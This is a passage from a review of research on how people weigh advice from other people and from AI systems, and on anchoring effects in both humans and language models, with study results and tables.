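One common explanation for discounting advice is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but see only a number from the advisor. Some discounting would then be sensible, because an estimate is easier to trust when its reasons are known. Another explanation is that people overrate their own ability. The results in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* fit this second explanation. Participants who estimated numbers of coins were very confident in their first estimates, had little trust in the advisor and gave the advice a weight of only 0.24. In the round with the largest errors, their first estimates averaged 177 coins too low, and their estimates after the advice were still 113 too low.

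Soll and Mannes tested both explanations in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* and found neither adequate. Some judges could no longer see the clues behind their first estimate, which should have reduced their access to their reasons, but they discounted advice just as much. Judges did overrate themselves compared with their advisors, but the discounting remained after Soll and Mannes adjusted for this. People often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates from others, even though both groups had received the same feedback about the accuracy of past estimates.

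People seem to weigh advice differently once they have formed an opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who had not yet formed one weighed several advisors' estimates much more evenly. A person who asks an assistant before making an estimate might therefore avoid egocentric discounting, but would lose the chance to contribute an independent estimate.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, separated people's real first answers from the answers they believed they had given. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. The researchers then showed each person their earlier answers beside those of other participants and let them revise. For Brazil, they secretly swapped the labels. For example, someone who had said 72 would see 67 labelled as their own answer and 72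 as another participant's. About three quarters said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the swap.

In all four experiments of this kind, people leaned towards the number they believed was theirs. If people favour their own estimates because they remember good reasons for them, those who missed the swap should have favoured 72. They might have made up reasons for the swapped-in number on the spot, but time pressure, which should have made this harder, didn't weaken the preference.

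Trouche and colleagues suggest that the preference for one's own view evolved as a defence. Other people have different interests from ours and may mislead us, so it is safer to favour our own view until an advisor shows competence, honesty or good arguments. This explains why the preference might exist, but not what happens in the judge's mind. If so, people should have less reason to discount an advisor with no interests of its own.

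In two experiments reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial agent's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers built seven agents for each person from that person's own results, including one that was more accurate than the person and one that copied the person's accuracy and confidence. For every trial, they calculated the best final answer the person could have given with the information available.

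People gave better agents more weight, but they still relied too much on their own answers and fell furthest short of the best possible result with the better agents. In the second experiment, the researchers told people their own accuracy and the agent's, and the errors persisted, so overrating oneself can't be the whole explanation. Suspicion of the advisor's motives doesn't fit well either, though an evolved habit of suspicion could persist where it serves no purpose. People may also anchor on their first estimate when making the final one.

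### Keeping, adopting and compromising

Soll and Larrick pointed out that judges typically show the same mix of keeping, adopting and compromising as the game-show contestants. If judges keep their own estimate 36% of the time, adopt the advice 14% of the time and average the two the other 50% of the time, their average weight on the advice is 0.39.

Because of this pattern, discounting advice reduces accuracy more than the average weight suggests. Suppose two parties are equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. A judge who always gave the advice a weight of 0.39 would have an error variance of 0.52, close to the best possible 0.50. The mixture of strategies gives 0.75, unless judges can tell when to keep their own estimate and when to adopt the advice. If they can't, most of the loss comes from choosing one estimate instead of combining the two, and only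 a little from favouring their own.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 revisions from 49 studies to see how common each strategy is. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice outright. But both studies and individuals varied widely, and in some studies people rejected the advice more often than they compromised.

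Separating the strategies can also show why people give some advice little weight. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals. Judges gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, the low weight came mainly from judges who didn't revise at all, perhaps because they saw little point in a small correction. Encouraging those judges to revise is a different task from persuading people who already compromise to move closer to the advice.

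The weight of advice measures only how much people revise their answer to the question at hand. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt had people estimate distances between capitals, and found that advice on one distance improved their first estimates of later ones, particularly when the advice was good. This was probably because people noticed that their estimates were generally too high or too low. Someone who uses the same AI system every day might learn from it in the same way, which would improve their first estimates but also make them less independent of the AI's.

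### Advice from algorithms and AI assistants

Early experiments on algorithmic advice seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018 they reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person.

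These findings can both be true if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the 2019 data and found that the label mainly affected whether people adopted the advice outright. Both laypeople and experts adopted algorithmic advice more often, but those who compromised didn't move noticeably further towards it.

Doctors have also given algorithmic advice a fairly high weight. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi and colleagues (2022) gave general practitioners descriptions of patients with possible cancer symptoms and then an algorithm's estimate of the risk. According to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, the average weight was 0.54. Whether this was enough depends on how much more accurate the algorithm was than the doctors.

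Newer experiments give little reason to expect a general preference for or against AI. In the forecasting game run by Liu and Sinchaisri, the 95% confidence intervals for the fitted weights overlapped widely, at 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI system, 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert. Each source also came with its own forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so even a clear difference between the weights could have come from the tasks.

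The average of the individual ratios, which is closer to the usual method, was near the meta-analysis figure of 0.39 for each of the three sources. By that measure, people treated advice labelled as AI much like advice from a person. However, the advice was only a number with a label, and a chatbot that explains its forecast could have more influence.

When people saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the city's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own forecast. The two AIs together received 0.65, the same as the city's AI received when it was shown alone. Adding a second AI seems to have split the first one's influence between the two, while people's own forecasts kept about the same weight.

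An experiment that displays AI advice automatically can overstate how much an optional assistant would influence people, because people can't weigh advice they haven't seen. In ten rounds of the game, participants had to type a short code against the clock to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it 51% of the time when they had ten seconds to type four characters, but only 20% of the time when they had eight seconds to type ten characters. Much of this drop came from failed attempts, since the share who tried fell only from 54% to 42%. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained the advice and only three obtained it in every round.

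Information about accuracy seems to affect how much people rely on advice more than the type of advisor does. Cillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and human-in-the-loop systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgement. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't rely on their advice more than on the others'. When told how accurate the sources were, participants used all three types more and relied most on the more accurate sources, regardless of type.

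This is compatible with the results of Zonca and colleagues, whose participants still used advice poorly after learning how accurate both parties were, because accuracy information can improve people's use of advice without improving it enough. An AI company or employer that wants people to rely on a system appropriately would therefore do better to publish the system's accuracy on the task than to advertise that a human checks it, but shouldn't expect this to solve the problem.

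### When the person knows something the algorithm doesn't

Even someone who gives an algorithm the right weight on average can use it badly. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 400 units of a product, and the manager predicts 540. The manager knows that a competing shop has just closed, which should add about 100 sales, and the algorithm has no data on this. The best forecast is probably around 500, the algorithm's number plus the effect of the closure. If the manager averages the two forecasts, they get 470, which is too low.

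For another product, the algorithm again predicts 400 and the manager, who this time has no extra information, predicts 340. If the algorithm is generally much better at using the data they share, the manager should stay close to 400, but averaging gives 370. Giving the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.5 is therefore too much for the first product and too little for the second.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe naïve advice-weighting, in which people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They showed the expected bias, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

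They then tested two remedies. The first was to tell people which kinds of information the algorithm used, without explaining how it turned them into a prediction. This helped people judge when to depart from its advice and reduced prediction error by 25%. The second was to encourage people to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for information it lacked, instead of averaging. This reduced error by 34%.

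The second remedy works best when the algorithm handles the shared information better than the person does. It also requires people to know what information the algorithm has used. This is fairly easy for a sales model with a fixed list of inputs, but much harder for a chatbot that may have used news of the competitor's closure. A user could ask the chatbot what it took into account, though its account of its own reasoning may be wrong, or tell it about the closure and ask for a new forecast.

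The average weight of advice can't reveal this problem, because a manager who follows the algorithm on ordinary products and overrules it on unusual ones may have the same average as one who always splits the difference. People who stick with their own answer on some questions and adopt the advice on others benefit only if they tend to keep their own answer when they know more.

### Several AI advisors

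People can now ask several AI systems the same question, but having more advisors doesn't necessarily make people's answers more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba used decision trees, simple models that classify a case by applying a series of tests, and had GPT-4o put the reasons for each prediction into words. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people's first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

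With three advisors instead of one, people's final accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% when predicting incomes, and from 64% to 68% when predicting whether someone would want a second date. The number of advisors had no clear effect on accuracy in predicting reoffending. Five advisors weren't clearly better than one on any task, though with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

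How much the advisors agreed with each other made a much larger difference. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI, or with the majority of a panel, switched to its answer.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
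| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter in a panel of five made people noticeably less likely to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop in the income task was too small to be statistically clear. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a dissenter relieves some of the pressure to conform. But a dissenter is also evidence that the majority may be wrong, which could make people less likely to switch even if they felt no pressure.

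If every AI were right 70% of the time on every case and erred independently, a 3–2 majority would be exactly as strong evidence as one AI's answer, because the two dissenters would cancel out two of the majority. But people switched less often for a 3–2 majority than for a single AI, which may have been sensible, since the cases that divide a panel are probably harder than average. Still, hearing from five divided advisors didn't clearly improve accuracy on any task, and it left people less confident on the income and reoffending tasks.

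Making the AIs seem more human had little effect. A further 88 people received advice from panels of three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. These people were no more accurate, and no more likely to follow the advice, than people who saw the plain version.

Unanimous panels caused the most problems in the income task. People who were wrong switched to the right answer 90% of the time when a unanimous panel of three had it, but people who were right gave up their answer 79% of the time when the panel was wrong. After disagreeing with such a panel, people ended up right in only 57% of cases. These rates imply the panel was right in only about half of those disagreements, so following it brought little benefit.

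Three independent advisors with 70% accuracy would have been right in well over 80% of such disagreements. The trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. People who compare answers from several chatbots could have the same problem, because companies train their chatbots on much of the same text.

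## Anchoring on the first judgement, in people and in language models

Advice gives a judge both another party's opinion and a number to think about, and even a meaningless number can act as an anchor. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The wheel stopped at 10 for some people and 65 for others, as Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts in *Anchors in the Machine*. The median estimate was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one.

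Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), cited in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), found that experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards randomly generated numbers.

### Two explanations of anchoring

The first explanation is that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Someone who sees 65 thinks it is too high and works downwards, but stops at the first number that seems plausible. Someone who sees 10 works upwards and stops at the low end of the plausible range. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* uses this account to explain how an early test result or triage label can distort a later diagnosis. If this explanation is right, people in a hurry should anchor more, because they have less time to adjust. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found this for people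 working with AI, according to *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed instead that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. To decide whether the percentage is above or below 65, people consider whether it could be 65 and recall facts that fit a high number, such as how many African countries they can name. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes this account. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that a number can shift estimates even when nobody has asked for a comparison with it, which this account explains less well. The two processes could also work together, with the anchor both supplying a starting point and biasing what people recall.

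### The weight people give to useless advice

A judge who moves towards a reliable advisor's number may be anchoring on it, using it sensibly, or both. Researchers can separate the two by giving judges useless advice, for which the best weight is zero. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) presented judges with estimates labelled as the output of a random number generator, and the judges still put some weight on them. According to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on egocentric discounting, they gave these estimates about as much weight as advice from people not labelled as highly expert.

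The judges may have assumed that the generator drew from a sensible range, which would have made its numbers slightly informative. This assumption is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judges gave some weight even to wildly implausible numbers, though less than to plausible ones.

This result makes an ordinary weight of advice harder to interpret. Part of the average weight of 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues may have nothing to do with trust, even though the figure seems to show that people trust advice too little. The same person can give too little weight to a good advisor and too much to a random number. The result also suggests that distrust only partly protects people. Someone who thinks a chatbot's forecast is worthless will probably still make an estimate closer to it than if they had never seen it.

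Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also asked some judges to think of reasons why the advice might be right, which increased the weight they gave it, and others to think of reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced it. This fits the idea that anchors work through the evidence people recall, but supports it only weakly, because anyone weighing real advice would also be swayed by the reasons they had just thought of.

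### The judge's own estimate as an anchor

A judge who answers before seeing advice has two anchors, their own first estimate and the advisor's answer. Suppose a person's unaided estimate is 100 and an AI's is 160. If the two estimates are equally accurate and independent, the best final answer is their average, 130. If the person writes down 100 first and then adjusts too little, they might answer 115. If they see 160 before thinking about the question and adjust too little from there, they might answer 145.

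Both answers are 15 away from the best one, but the first gives the AI too little weight and the second gives it too much. The second person never recorded an initial estimate, so a study of the weight of advice would include only the first answer, with a weight of 0.25.

Changing the order therefore replaces one risk with the other. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with teachers in training, suggests why. Answering first gives people something to compare the AI's recommendation with, which can make bad advice easier to notice. It may also commit them to their answer, so that they revise too little when the advice is good. The experiment didn't measure either process directly.

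### Seeing the AI's answer first

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* gives the medical imaging terms for these arrangements. With a second-reader system, the radiologist reads the image alone and then reviews it with the AI's results. With a concurrent reader, the radiologist sees the AI's results from the start. With a first reader, the AI picks out candidates and the radiologist checks them.

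Wrong AI suggestions can have a very large effect on how radiologists read images. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These figures can't separate anchoring from trust built by the first ten suggestions, and they don't show how the radiologists would have done if they had judged first.

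*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

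The best evidence of anchoring comes from how the AI displayed its results. It showed its confidence in every finding, but added a red triangle only when that confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 61% have almost the same evidence behind them, so the triangle should make little difference. Yet crossing the threshold raised the chance of reporting a finding by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start, compared with 11 points among those who had judged first.

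This extra influence was mostly on less serious findings. The two groups reported similar shares of the AI-flagged findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%), which suggests that the radiologists relied less on the flags when more was at stake. Fogliato and colleagues chose this split after seeing their main results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

AI advice may also have more influence when it comes before other evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading an AI summary and user reviews. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. If the only cause were that people give more weight to whatever they read first, the reviews should also have had more influence when they came first. Perhaps a summary adds less once people have read the reviews themselves.

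### Whether judging first protects people

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the benefits of judging before seeing an AI's assessment can easily be overstated. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in one of the three cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the rating the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

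This comparison shows that seeing a wrong answer does harm, but only one of the two groups had seen it. The judge-first group then saw the AI's assessment too, and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the AI-first group's 34.2% at the same step.

After seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 32 of the 74 people in the judge-first group gave the right rating, 10 gave the AI's, and 32 chose "medium". Counting only those who fully adopted the AI's rating would therefore miss most of its influence.

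A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had seen it gave an average rating of 28. Once everyone had seen the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of those who saw the AI's assessment first were right on all three misleading cases.

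By contrast, the radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Expertise probably explains some of the difference, but the screens may have mattered too. The radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they changed them. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made the AI's answer the starting point even for people who had already given their own. Asking for a first judgement may do little good if the next screen replaces it with the AI's answer.

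Earlier studies also disagree. Fogliato and colleagues report that people who judged first relied less on wrong AI advice in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, were marginally more accurate in one by Green and Chen, and showed no difference in an earlier experiment by Fogliato's team.

### What judging first costs

People's anchoring on their own answers does more harm when the AI is more accurate than they are. For *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first answer, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

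Whether this stubbornness helps people depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. People therefore ended up right in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13, or 17 to 18 in all. They would have been right in 21 if they had always adopted the AI's answer. They did worse because they rejected about 14 of its corrections and avoided only about 10 of its errors.

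Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which one person judges independently and a second person settles any disagreement with the AI. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people AI advice, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong. Because the procedure adds another person and never asks the first one to revise, the average gain supports combining independent judgements more than it supports judging first.

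When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. The first person switched to the AI's answer about half as often. Commitment to the first answer probably explains some of this gap. But people who got a case wrong may also have been worse than average at judging that kind of case, and so less able to recognise the right answer.

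In the veterinary study, the AI was right about 94% of the time. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start were 96% accurate when it was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong. Those who judged before seeing the results scored 94% and 66%. Seeing the AI first therefore raised accuracy by 2 points when it was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong, so it is better overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. That break-even point could be very different in reality, because the estimate comes from only 19 people. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 7% of findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

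Doctors working with a language model also did slightly better when they saw the AI's opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen report a trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. In a trial of this size, a three-point gap is weak evidence about which order is better, but both orders were clearly more useful than working without the AI.

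Judging first can also take longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies of lung scans, found that radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they read each scan before seeing the AI's findings than when they had the findings from the start, but they spent more time on each scan. The veterinary radiologists took about as long either way, but those who judged first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That last effect could do harm, because a disagreement with an accurate AI is a good reason to ask someone else.

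### Measuring anchoring in language models

*From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the clinical trial, also reports that clinicians influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinions. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's opinion included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% when the clinician did. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong to list those diagnoses, since they were useful evidence. Judging first protected clinicians from the AI's influence, but a clinician who then took the match as independent confirmation would have been mistaken in many of these cases.

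To measure anchoring without useful evidence in the way, researchers ask a model the same question with a high anchor and with a low one. The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995 for experiments on people:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. In the United Nations experiment, the answers were 20 points apart and the anchors were 55 points apart, so the index was 0.36. Like the weight of advice, the index measures movement as a share of a distance, but it doesn't require an initial estimate and can't show how far any single answer moved.

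Huang and colleagues used this index on 60 questions, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. They first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, such as 2,500, and then asked for a number. They repeated each question 100 times with each anchor and counted it as anchored if the answers differed between anchors by a statistically significant amount and the index was above 0.4. They began another 40 questions with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and counted a question as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

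| Model | Average index | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6, so these models were anchored about as much as people or somewhat less. But the comparison is rough, because the human scores come from different questions. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect in models. Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign when a model's answers moved away from the anchors, so those changes also counted as anchoring. For irrelevant numbers, they measured how much the answers changed but not whether they moved towards the number.

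### Newer models and the role of confidence

Jhang (2026) tested newer models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5. Because these are equally far from the truth as ratios, Jhang used logarithms in the index. If the truth is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80. A model that answers 130 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one has an index of ln(130/110) / ln(180/80), or about 0.21.

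Jhang presented each anchor both as the output of an unrelated random number generator and as a figure from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for the random source from the index for the reliable one separates the model's response to the source from its response to the number alone. This comparison is the closest equivalent for models to the random-number test used on human judges.

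With random anchors, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an average of 0.04. The small Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, so its answers moved almost as far apart as the anchors. The strong models' low scores don't prove that they can ignore anchors, because an anchor won't sway a person or a model that already has the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them.

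In another of Jhang's experiments, the models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone, a question with no answer to look up. They first read either that one option was a randomly chosen default or that an independent adviser had recommended it. Jhang did not confirm an effect of the random default in any model, but the adviser's recommendation shifted every model's judgement by more than five percentage points. A judge who separates advice from irrelevant cues should behave this way, though the defaults were labels, and numbers may be harder to disregard.

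A model's confidence seems to affect anchoring more than its accuracy does. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate (described in Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*). A model that keeps its answer when a user suggests a different number may therefore be right or wrong, and one that changes its answer may have started with a better one.

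A user's number is likely to influence a model most on forecasts and other judgements that nobody can look up, since models have less reason to be confident about them. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* shows how much confidence can differ between tasks. Jev, an AI decision model, answered nine trick questions correctly all 500 times the researchers asked each one, with an average confidence above 85%. On a shoplifting case that began with an irrelevant roll of two dice, its average confidence ranged from 0.8% after a 12 to 17.6% after a 7.

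### Where in the network the effect lies

Researchers can trace anchoring inside a model by comparing a run that includes the anchor with one that doesn't. They copy internal values from one run into the other and measure how much of the difference in the answer this restores. If copying the values from one layer restores most of the difference, that layer probably carries much of the effect.

Huang and colleagues did this with ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the network, so the researchers describe anchoring as a shallow effect. Owusu and colleagues studied 100 questions in two Llama and two Qwen models. They put a sentence about a slot machine's number before each question and, for comparison, replaced the number with a string of Xs. Each question had nine possible answers, including the true value and both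 anchors.

They measured the score the model gave to the correct option minus the score it gave to the anchor. If this margin falls from 5 to 2 when the anchor is present, the model has shifted toward the anchor, even if it still answers correctly. The margin shrank on average in all four models. Answers changed most in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the version trained further to follow users' requests. A high anchor moved its average answer by 20% of the range of options, or about seven days on a question with options from 15 to 49 days.

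The pathways behind the effect lay mostly in earlier layers in the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. Within each model, high and low anchors acted through nearly the same pathways, which suggests a general mechanism that makes any number in the prompt more available as an answer. However, the test may have favoured such a mechanism, because the anchor was always one of the options and the model only had to match it.

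### Reasoning, warnings and several estimates

Reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring in the tests by Huang and colleagues, at 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, anchored on 27%, and a gap of a few points on 100 questions could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 had also drafted the questions. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) give some support for the idea that reasoning models anchor less in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, which found the same pattern in simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun (2026), cited by Jhang, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step.

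Warnings have worked poorly against anchoring. Telling a model to think carefully and cautiously about the question slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 35% to 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. Inviting the model to improve its answer in a second turn raised the share to 38% in Llama and 48% in Qwen. Lou and Sun found that an explicit instruction to ignore the anchor didn't remove the effect. Asking the model to set out a standard for its thinking before answering worked best, cutting the share to 25% in Llama, but the share in Qwen was still 41%.

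Asking for several estimates reduces anchoring in some models and increases it in others. Jhang asked for five estimates in a single response, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. The index for random anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. A remedy that works on one model therefore needs testing again on the next. Having to give five numbers may push a model to produce alternatives when it would otherwise copy the anchor, but may lead a model that would otherwise answer correctly to add numbers closer to the anchor. Jhang's data don't test this explanation.

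### How far the human explanations apply to models

Insufficient adjustment is a better explanation when a model reasons in text, because it can start from the user's number and revise it. It doesn't fit a model that answers at once, because that model writes down no starting point to adjust from. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it wasn't anchored. Other considerations may have weakened the anchor's influence, or the model may have been able to answer those questions without help.

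Selective retrieval has a closer parallel in language models, where a number in the prompt can give related information more influence on what the model produces next. Huang and colleagues call this a partial analogy. In people, making the comparison is thought to bring the biased evidence to mind, but in their tracing experiment, the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect on its later estimate. The wording of the question seems to have mattered more than any conclusion the model drew from it.

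Valencia-Clavijo warns against assuming that models share a human mechanism because their behaviour looks human. In tests of six small models, high anchors usually raised the estimates, but the anchor text's measured contribution to the output didn't always change in the same direction. Valencia-Clavijo left the wheel experiment out of the overall rankings because it is so famous that it may have appeared in the models' training data.

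The clearest difference between people and models is that people can't choose to forget a number they have seen, while a model without stored memory of earlier conversations can answer the question again in a new one. The new conversation contains neither the user's number nor the model's own earlier answer, which can also act as an anchor. A user who wants an independent estimate can therefore ask for it before giving their own, or start a new conversation if they have already mentioned a number. A hospital could similarly withhold the clinician's diagnoses from the AI until it has produced its own list.

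## How language models revise their answers when given advice

A language model has no access to its first answer once that answer is deleted from the prompt, so researchers can separate the effect of advice from the effect of seeing the first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by recording a model's answer, deleting it and asking again.

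### A question about latitude, asked twice

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers created the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by half, aiming for the model to answer correctly about 75% of the time.

The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its scores for the two answers, "a" and "b", rather than asking how confident it was. A language model computes a score for each possible next word before writing one, and these scores can be converted into probabilities. The resulting probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers first divided the scores by 3.3, the number that best matched the model's confidence to its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. If one option scored 5 higher than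 the other, the unadjusted confidence would be over 99% and the adjusted confidence 82%.

In the second turn, the model saw the question followed by either its own first answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt then described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advisor agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx". The advisor didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. They put 2,000 questions to the model in all 36 combinations of conditions.

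| Advice | Changed answer, first answer shown | Changed answer, first answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | close to 0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% is a baseline that follows from the other figures. With no advice and its first answer hidden, the model changes its answer only because its choice of words is partly random and the prompt is slightly different. Showing the first answer removed these changes and raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the model had no new evidence.

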